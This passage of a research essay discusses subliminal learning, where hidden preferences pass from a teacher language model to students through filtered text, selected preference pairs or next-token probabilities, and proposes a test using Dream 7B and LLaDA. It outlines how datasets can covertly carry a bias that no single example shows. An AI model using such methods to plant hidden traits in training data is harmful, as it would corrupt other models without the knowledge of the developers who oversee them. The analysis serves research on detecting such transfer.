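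Preferences may pass between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which this happened through filtered text. One of them, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, notes that a dataset can transmit signals that are invisible in any single example. Its method, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes it, gives a model a trait and then selects existing preference pairs according to how well that model agrees with them. The selected pairs can share a slight bias even though nobody wrote a suspicious answer. A judge such as GPT-4 could in principle leave a similar bias in UltraFeedback, and a recurrent or diffusion model might learn it.

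According to one interpretation, in lecture notes from MIT, these effects strengthen tendencies the student already had. If so, a student's pretraining data could matter more than its architecture. This interpretation may not cover every case, since *Beyond Owls* reports that learned abilities can also pass between models with a shared base. In one of its experiments, the student trained on 11,000 teacher-written answers to Alpaca prompts.

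### Visible content and hidden traits in another architecture

A refusal or a five-item list is visible in the text, so any architecture that can model the text can learn from it. Consistent with this, different architectures show similar gains in constraint following after the same tuning. Hidden traits that depend on shared weights should transfer much less easily between architectures.

Hidden traits are unlikely to explain the different results of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, because GPT and Qwen models wrote most of their post-training data and neither Olmo model shares a base with those models. Hidden traits are more plausible in converted models, which often share weights with their teacher.

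Training on a teacher's probabilities adds a risk because they contain information that the text does not. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text and match a biased teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher's preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In a related test between two sizes of Pythia, removing animal names from the loss eliminated almost all of the effect. The teacher had given those names extra probability even where the text never mentioned animals. A file of prompts and answers does not contain these probabilities, so a developer who reuses only the file avoids this risk.

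Dream 7B, the diffusion model adapted from Qwen2.5 7B, would be a good subject for a direct test. Researchers could give Qwen2.5 a preference, have it write number lists, and train both Dream and an ordinary copy of Qwen2.5 on them. They could also train LLaDA, which did not inherit Qwen2.5's weights, for comparison. If the preference passed to Dream but not to LLaDA, inherited weights would be the most likely reason, although the two models also differ in their later training.
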